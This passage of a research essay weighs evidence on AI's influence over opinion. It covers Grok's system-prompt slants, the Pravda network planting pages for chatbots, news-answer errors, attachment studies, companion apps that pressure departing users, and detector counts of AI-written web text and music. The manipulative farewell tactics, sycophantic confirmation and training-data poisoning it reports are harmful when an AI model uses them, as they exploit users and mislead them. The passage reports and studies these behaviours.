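Chinese training data alone can't explain this. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed the refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the gap, but human-directed censorship is the most plausible explanation.

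Editing a chatbot's system prompt is a much faster way to change its answers, as an incident with Grok showed in May 2025. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and replies publicly to users of his social network X. It began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, repeating a claim that Musk had circulated. According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

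In July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to a summary of the results by FlowingData (2025), xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left by 11 July. Grok also posted racist and antisemitic material that month, some of which xAI had to remove.

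People directed the July changes, but xAI had poor control over the results. Its next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. According to The Decoder, xAI said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model inferred that it should align with the company or Musk. If that is true, nobody directed this slant, and it doesn't show that Grok had an aim of its own. To address it, xAI added another instruction telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

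People noticed these incidents quickly because the slant was crude and the posts were public. A careful owner could be harder to catch. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports an anti-abortion slant in X's "Explain this post" feature, which Grok also powers, and traces it to specific design choices. Readers may not notice such a slant because an explanation under someone else's post looks much less like an argument than a rant does. It is unclear whether anyone at the company intended it.

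### Pages written for chatbots to find

Outsiders can also try to influence answers by publishing pages that a developer may collect for training or a chatbot may find in a search. The "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, said the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

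In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

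Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all the Pravda citations answered narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. A user would see the false answer only if they asked about an obscure claim and the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

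This is good evidence that millions of articles can't easily drown out a well-reported story. But it doesn't rule out deliberate planting, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a detail so obscure that nobody has debunked it. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure to false stories and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also collected all their answers on one day in April 2025, and those answers can't show whether training on Pravda's articles has changed a model's general tone. Some developers are taking precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed the network's sites from its training data.

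People direct the planting of articles, even when it fails. Its success seems to depend more on a lack of better articles than on the number planted.

### Ordinary mistakes

Most wrong answers from chatbots probably involve no propagandist. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters, mostly European, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems, such as a link that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31% of answers), and 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini, for example, treated a satirical Radio France segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but linked to a Telegraph video instead of the segment.

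The 45% covers answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing, and not only false answers. Gemini's poor sourcing raised the average considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. The testers asked each chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which gave it another way to fail. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and they didn't grade search results or newspaper articles for comparison. Still, the chatbots made real mistakes, though not in service of any particular aim.

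Chatbots make fewer mistakes when they don't have to find the source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries that three web browsers made of articles that were already open. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest could not be verified against the article. A language model graded the summaries, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the broadcasters' figures. But they suggest that finding and crediting sources is harder than summarizing them.

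The summaries also toned the news down. More than half of the summaries of angry articles were less angry than the original. The toning down was uneven between the two American parties. Articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary 41.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for articles hostile to Republicans. Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference may only reflect how journalists express praise and criticism. Either way, someone who reads only the summaries gets a slightly different political picture from someone who reads the articles, though this is probably unintended.

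More recent models still make factual errors. In a test by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained at least one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### When the chatbot is the one that corrects

People who ask a chatbot would otherwise have asked someone or something else, usually a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares the two. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The question about the monastery was one of the 30, and every chatbot rejected its premise.

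The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that they failed to challenge the falsehoods at all in 12 of 180 answers (about 7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the links did worse than the links. Google's were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. This matters because many more people read such summaries than get news from chatbots.

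NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, so the chatbots had a good chance of finding a correction. Google also objected that the questions were rare. But chatbots can reduce false beliefs with facts, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that chatbots had found him a correction that existed only in Turkish, which an ordinary English search would probably have missed.

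### One system or many

A newspaper can be far more slanted than a chatbot and still have less influence, because fewer people read it. About 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. If a slant shifted the opinions of all its users by one percentage point, the average shift among adults would be 0.44 points. A newspaper that 2% of adults read would have to shift its readers by 22 points to match that. But many people use ChatGPT only for recipes or office work. If the slant affected only the 13% of adults who get news from chatbots, and they all used the same one, the newspaper would have to shift its readers by 6.5 points.

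Small slants might also grow as people influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models a social network in which AI rewrites or explains users' posts, and finds that the network can amplify a small bias. The result comes from mathematics and simulations, and nobody has observed it in a real population.

ChatGPT has competitors. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 24% of adults use Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. Competition helps most when an owner imposes a slant. Musk could change Grok's instructions but not ChatGPT's, and users who disliked the result could leave. Competition helps much less if every model was trained on the same slanted text, such as state media, because switching chatbots wouldn't remove the slant.

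Users can also check answers, and some do. People who click through to news sites from chatbots are more likely to do so to verify the news than people who click through from search engines or social media. About half of Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, according to the Pew Research Center, but a third generally find it hard to tell what is true. Checking also does little against slanted emphasis, because a summary can be slanted but accurate, like the AI summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

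### Visits that no longer happen

People can check a chatbot's answers only if someone publishes the facts, and publishers earn money from visits. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of this gap exists because few people get news from chatbots. Only 9% did so in the countries where the institute asked this question, so nearly half of these users said they click through regularly, though they may exaggerate how often they do. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links.

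Records of what people do online suggest a larger loss from search summaries. When Pew tracked the browsing of 900 Americans in March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. The two kinds of search differed in other ways, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. The Financial Times has reported a 25% to 30% decline in readers arriving from search. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the fall to both AI answers and young people's preference for social video, but nobody has cleanly separated these causes.

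This part of Harari's prediction could come true even if few people ever treat a chatbot as their main source of news. Newspapers that are still useful can close if they lose enough visits, and some were already struggling before chatbots existed. Closures would also make chatbots less reliable. Abu-Fadel reports on a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so their work may not account for the whole difference. But if fewer reporters and volunteer editors cover obscure subjects, propagandists will have more data voids to fill.

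## Emotional attachment to chatbots as a means of influence

Harari worries more about chatbots that people love than about those they only ask for information. In a February 2026 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), he said that intimacy is the most powerful way to change minds. By intimacy he meant a relationship with someone you talk to often, perhaps every day, who knows your deepest fears and whose advice you take very seriously. In his view, algorithms spent the past decade competing for people's attention and now compete for their intimacy.

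The argument that chatbots could influence people through emotional attachment depends on three claims: people become attached to chatbots, attachment makes them easier to influence, and someone, or the AI system itself, uses that influence. There is good evidence that people become attached, and there is also evidence that companion apps use emotional appeals to keep them talking. But hardly anyone has tested whether attachment makes people easier to influence.

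### How many people turn to AI for company

Before a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults how they used AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used apps built for companionship. The question was broad enough to count someone who had asked for advice once after a bad day.

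Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that a similar share of teenagers had tried one at least once, and about half used one regularly. Harari told his interviewer that toddlers already spend more time with AI than with their parents or friends, but gave no figures.

A smaller group of users is deeply involved with chatbots. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which users seemed strongly attached to Claude, they found that it most often served as a substitute therapist and was also commonly a romantic partner. Some users gave their partner a name and an anniversary date. More than half of those with the most elaborate romances said the relationship was real and not a game.

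### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users called the new model "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026.

Many users wrote about losing GPT-4o as if someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes one user who called the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another user credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart".

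People protested for reasons other than grief, too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from Keep4o, the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 15% described experiences with the model, and slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 11% were about organising the campaign, and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. Some people just complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly. The posts show that attachment can be intense, but they come from people who cared enough to protest, so they can't show how common it was among ChatGPT's users.

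### What makes people attached

A chatbot is easier to confide in when it is always available, agrees with the user, remembers past conversations and keeps a stable persona. Suppose a woman tells one at two in the morning that she has quarrelled with her sister. It takes her side, and the next evening it asks in its usual teasing tone whether the sister has called. A friend might have been asleep, forgotten the quarrel or told her that she was in the wrong. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how confiding in a chatbot can become self-reinforcing. Affirming replies that seem free of judgment encourage people to disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it.

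The evidence for these features is uneven. Users who grieved over GPT-4o still had a capable chatbot but missed a particular character, which suggests that a stable persona matters a great deal.

Training chatbots on people's ratings can make them more likely to agree with users, because people may reward flattery. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that its 1,500 participants did not prefer a more sycophantic adviser, and that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. People who want advice on a decision may want less flattery than people who want company.

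Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most measures. Friendly models without memory also seemed more personal than unfriendly ones, so a warm manner may create some of the impression that the chatbot knows its user. These averages may not reflect the most attached people, though. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data wrote "memory files" to preserve their partner's identity between sessions, and message limits distressed them. Neither trial described below varied availability separately.

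People seem to bond less with a chatbot when they know it is a machine. Dolan (2026), in *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, reports an experiment in which AI created more closeness than human partners did during deep conversations, as long as participants believed it was human. People could still bond with a partner they knew was AI, but they felt less connected.

### A month with a chatbot

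Kirk and colleagues tested how friendliness affects attachment. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 using a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of the study's 2,028 adults talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

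At first, people found the friendlier versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who had talked to the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew during the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

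About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. When people also talked about personal matters instead of politics, the increase was about one person in every 11. Kirk and colleagues identified the pattern from changes in ratings, so it is a warning sign that doesn't establish that anyone was dependent.

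People became most attached when the model was moderately friendly, and the friendliest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway from the unmodified Llama's level of friendliness to the level that produced the strongest attachment.

Friendlier versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time, and after a month Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a separate study, in which people talked to the AI only once, suggests that those who had personal conversations missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

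*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the same length by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

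People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. Chatbots replacing friends would explain this, but participants chose how long to talk, so a breakup in the second week, for example, could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The researchers also randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different topics, which gives stronger evidence, but those results were mixed. At equal amounts of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics, which is surprising if confiding in a chatbot creates dependence.

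Other research has found benefits. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work, partly by the same researchers, in which talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week reduced loneliness because people felt heard. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that found good and bad effects in the same users. Both were stronger when the companion appeared in augmented reality.

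These results can all be true, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening, or even a week, without making someone less lonely a month later. None of these trials followed people for longer than about a month. Harari is most concerned about children who learn what friendship is from an AI, and about the effects on their relationships fifteen or twenty years later. Four-week trials of adults provide little evidence about those effects.

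### Does attachment make people easier to influence?

Experiments that vary people's attachment to a chatbot and then measure how far it can change their opinions or decisions are almost entirely missing.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing this argument. People who talked to the friendlier versions scored almost 3 points higher on reliance, a measure that included acting on the AI's advice. After a month, they were also more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect. But a machine that talks about its feelings gives people a reason, however poor, to think it has some, which it doesn't do for political questions such as immigration. About half of the participants spent the month discussing politics, which would have been a good opportunity to test whether friendliness changes political opinions,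 but the main results cover only people's wellbeing and their views of AI.

A few experiments have varied rapport briefly. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had a participant and an AI agent listen together to another agent's arguments. The participant's attitude changed most when the listening agent was persuaded and the session had started with an icebreaker. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites work in which warm, competent chatbots were better at getting people to donate to charity. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier findings on warmth as mixed, and one study it cites found that a warm manner didn't make people more accepting of chatbots. A friendly tone or an icebreaker also differs greatly from a relationship of several months. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations, but it randomized which model they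 talked to, not how attached they were.

Harari is more confident than the evidence about human friends warrants. According to *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, psychologists have done surprisingly little direct testing of whether liking someone makes people comply with them. Romance fraud suggests that it can, since victims send their savings to people they have never met. But the known victims are the people who paid, and nobody knows how many others became suspicious when asked for money.

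Sharma and colleagues found that, among real conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or actions, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user seemed more attached. Of the four factors they studied, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest associations. This fits Harari's argument, but a crisis might also explain the pattern, since it could lead someone both to cling to a chatbot and to act rashly. A language model also rated both the attachment and the harm, so its errors on the two could be related.

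In most of the conversations that could distort beliefs, users were looking for confirmation and Claude provided it. This kind of influence makes people more certain of what they already think. When Conlon and Schwardmann gave people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision, the advice also favoured whatever the user was already leaning towards, but it was informative enough to make people's decisions less polarised overall. This reduction in polarisation was smaller when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic.

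Harari's argument has an internal problem. If people become attached to a chatbot partly because it agrees with them, a company that wants to use it to make them switch political parties has to make it disagree with them, which could weaken the attachment. Human friends do change each other's minds, but people expect friends to disagree with them sometimes. Disagreement may do more damage when it comes from a chatbot that has praised a user's every decision for a year.

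Attachment could still extend a chatbot's influence by making people more willing to listen, even if it doesn't make the arguments more convincing. This is plausible but untested. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla was reassuring only because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. But someone who would ignore a lecture on taxes from an AI office assistant might listen to it from a companion chatbot.

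Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving people a friendly or a cold chatbot for a month, then having it make the same argument, word for word, to half of each group. If the argument moved opinions by 10 points among users of the cold chatbot and 14 points among users of the friendly one, friendliness would have added 4 points. The test would reveal little about the strongest attachments, however, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to fall in love with a chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues' friendlier versions made people only 6 points sadder at the end of a conversation.

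### What the Lemoine case shows

As an example of influence through emotional attachment, Harari cited Blake Lemoine, who lost his job at Google after calling its chatbot LaMDA sentient. Harari asked what else AI could get people to do if it could get them to risk their jobs.

Lemoine acted on his conviction by publishing a conversation in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off, and by trying to find it a lawyer. But the case doesn't show that attachment changed his mind. He may have grown fond of LaMDA because he already thought it was a person, and he said that his view of its sentience rested on his religious beliefs. This was a case of undirected influence, since there is no sign that Google or LaMDA was trying to recruit him. He brought up sentience himself, and a model trained on human writing can easily produce a moving account of the fear of death.

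Harari predicted that others would use attachment to sell products and political candidates, but none of these cases shows that. Lemoine's new belief was about LaMDA, and he took the risk for LaMDA's sake. The Keep4o campaigners acted on behalf of GPT-4o, and the belief that shifted in Kirk and colleagues' trial was about AI. These cases suggest a narrower danger, that attached users will resist attempts to change or shut down an AI system. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* saw the GPT-4o campaign as a safety concern for this reason.

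### Chatbots that won't let people leave

The clearest evidence that anyone exploits people's feelings for chatbots involves keeping users in an app longer. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so the rate across all six was 31%.

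The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion either wished them well or used one of five tactics from the apps. The table shows what people did next, on average.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
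| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics worked, but the plea most likely to cause guilt was the least effective. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra time. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who told the pleading companion to take care of itself.

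This is fairly plainly manipulation, because the tactics delay people who have said they want to leave. But it hardly depends on attachment, since these people had used the companion for only 15 minutes. Guilt might work better on someone who has used the same companion for a year. The tactics also delayed people by at most about a minute and a half, while the political conversations that shifted opinions by about ten points lasted nine minutes on average.

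Most of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, and keeping people in the app longer can increase all three. The benefit to the company is less clear in the long run. De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit or criticise the app, which a company would miss if it tracked only minutes of use.

It is also unclear whether anyone instructed the chatbots to reply this way. Some of the apps offer characters written by users, and a character written to be jealous will object when the user leaves. Training a model to keep conversations going could have the same result without any instruction. Kirk and colleagues see a similar pressure on general-purpose chatbots, because developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing. In their test of 100 models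 released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

None of these studies documents a company, party or government using a companion to change its users' political opinions. Such an attempt might not reach many people, since only 4% of adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey turned to AI for company every day. Even a single owner of all their chatbots would have to move these users' opinions by 25 points to shift the national average by one point. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved opinions by less than 25 points. If a third of adults turned to AI for company every day, a shift of 3 points among them would be enough.

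## How much new writing and music is machine-made, and who reads or hears it

People who never open a chatbot can still read and hear machine-made work. This kind of cultural displacement is the easiest to count, but a count can mislead if it confuses the share of supply with the share of attention. The share of supply is the fraction of new works that are machine-made, and the share of attention is the fraction of reading, listening or viewing that goes to them. If a program writes 900 novels this year and people write 100, machine-made novels are 90% of the supply. If nobody opens any of the 900, their share of attention is zero, and the main harm is that readers have more trouble finding the other 100.

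Machines now produce a large share of new web text and music. Machine-made music accounts for a tiny share of what people listen to, but it is much less certain how much of what people read is machine-written.

### How programs recognise machine-written text

Few web pages are labelled as human or machine writing, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that estimate whether a text came from a language model. Some detectors, such as those from the company Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Others need no labelled examples. Binoculars, for instance, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. Text from a language model is usually more predictable than human writing because the model is built to produce likely words.

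But human writing can be predictable too. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system built on Binoculars that misjudged a website hosting the Bible as machine-generated, even though the copy tested dated from 2014. Language models learn from so many copies of the Bible that they can easily predict its verses.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors mistakenly flag human text, using pages that the web archive Common Crawl had collected before 2022. Language models had written hardly anything on the web by then, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram, a freely available detector, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. In a separate test on labelled texts, it detected about 72% of the English texts that were fully machine-written.

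The formula for estimating the share of machines among survey respondents, (f − q) ÷ (s − q), also works here. If Open Pangram flagged 20% of today's English pages, the true share would be (20 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate false-alarm rates by language, text length and kind of site. The correction is least reliable for languages other than English, where Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written test texts.

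The correction works for large numbers of pages but can't show who wrote a particular page. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

### Three counts of the web

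Three 2026 studies of AI text on the web give figures that seem to contradict one another. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages newly added to the Internet Archive each month from August 2022 to May 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 snapshots. All three studies' figures include text that AI edited as well as text it wrote.

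| Study | Pages counted | Date | Machine-written or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | 33% |

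The age of the pages explains a good part of the disagreement, because every snapshot of the web contains many pages written before ChatGPT existed. When Bestvater and colleagues removed pages from before its release, the share rose from 10% to 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those are probably mostly articles and blog posts. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is also partly luck, since their figure describes pages that were new in mid-2025, while Bestvater and colleagues' figure averages over nearly four years.

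The gap between two studies of English pages in Common Crawl, a month apart and using the same detector, is harder to explain. Pew put the machine-made share at 10%, while Visokay and colleagues put it at 33%. The second study excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of all captured pages. If all the pages Pew flagged were among the longer ones, its share would rise to about 17%. Pew also didn't correct for detector errors. Its version of the detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of machine text, correcting for both kinds of error would raise the 17% to about 23%.

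Pew's researchers had far fewer false alarms on old pages, so they probably also set a stricter threshold, which would miss more machine text. If it caught only half of that text, the estimate would rise to 33%, matching the other study. This reconciliation is rough and rests on assumptions nobody has tested, but it shows that Pew's 10% is best read as a minimum.

Word and punctuation counts support the general trend without relying on an AI detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as frequent as in 2023, and words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled in frequency.

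The studies also differ on whether growth is speeding up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that machines write about half of new English articles and that this share barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026. Both findings could be right, because the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages accumulate, even when the share among new pages stays the same.

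These figures don't cover social networks, apps or sites that require a login. The detectors need at least a long paragraph of text, so the figures don't apply to individual posts and comments, which make up much of what people read online.

### Who comes across machine-written pages

Machine-written pages are most common on the sites people are least likely to see. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a measure of how often someone clicking links at random would land on a site. In the top group, a few hundred sites such as those of Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text. In the lowest group, which includes a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, the figure was 27.5%. It was about 6% for government and university sites and 29.5% for commercial (.com) sites.

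The top group holds about 4% of pages but would receive 30% of the random clicker's visits. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that 16% to 21% of all the clicker's visits would be to machine-written pages, somewhat less than those pages' 24% share of the total. Real readers go to sites they know, follow links from friends or use a search engine rather than clicking at random.

Search results give a better idea of what people are offered. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to questions through Bing in 2025 and classified 18,169 of the websites in the results. They judged each site from 15 pages, which was much more accurate than judging a single page. At least 13.6% of the sites were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the questions returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the share of mostly machine-written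 sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026.

The Bing result shows that search engines don't filter out this material, but it counts appearances, not visits, and a site in eighteenth place gets few clicks. Machine-written text has also reached newspapers, which have regular readers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. None of these studies measures how much time people spend reading machine-written text.

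There is little sign that most of it is propaganda. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services, and less likely to try to keep readers through subscriptions. These sites seem to earn their money from people who visit once. Any influence they have on readers is mostly undirected.

### Which fears about the web came true

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about machine-written text. They first surveyed 853 Americans, and a majority agreed with a statement of each fear. They then checked whether each feared change grew along with the monthly share of machine-written text.

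Pages did change in two of these ways: they became more alike in what they said, and they became more cheerful. The loss of variety also matters for the models that train on these pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, machine-written or machine-edited pages scored 0.70 for positive tone, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Some of the cheerfulness may come from the pages' purpose, since sites that sell things tend to be upbeat whoever writes them.

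Dolezal and colleagues found no significant evidence for the other four fears: more false statements, fewer links to sources, longer and emptier text, and a uniform style. Three-quarters of the people they surveyed believed false information was becoming more common, and 83% believed individual styles were disappearing.

These null results don't rule out modest effects. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for uniform style was 0.24, so the effect could be real but too small for this study to detect. The test of false statements was even weaker. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, for a total of at most 250 articles, or seven or eight per month. A sample that small could easily miss a modest rise in errors. The study is still evidence against a dramatic collapse in accuracy, at least up to May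 2025.

### Music that hardly anyone plays

Music offers much better data on attention, because streaming services record every play. The French service Deezer has run its own AI-music detector on new uploads since January 2025. It looks for faint traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. These are Deezer's own figures, and it sells the detector to others.

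The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) traces the rise in AI music's share of daily uploads from about 10% in January 2025. Michigan Public (2025) and The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* give the figures for August 2025 and April 2026, and the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Σχεδόν τα μισά τραγούδια που δημιουργούνται από AI δεν έχουν παιχτεί ποτέ* (2026) gives the figures for January 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

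| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| August 2025 | 30,000 | 20% | 120,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
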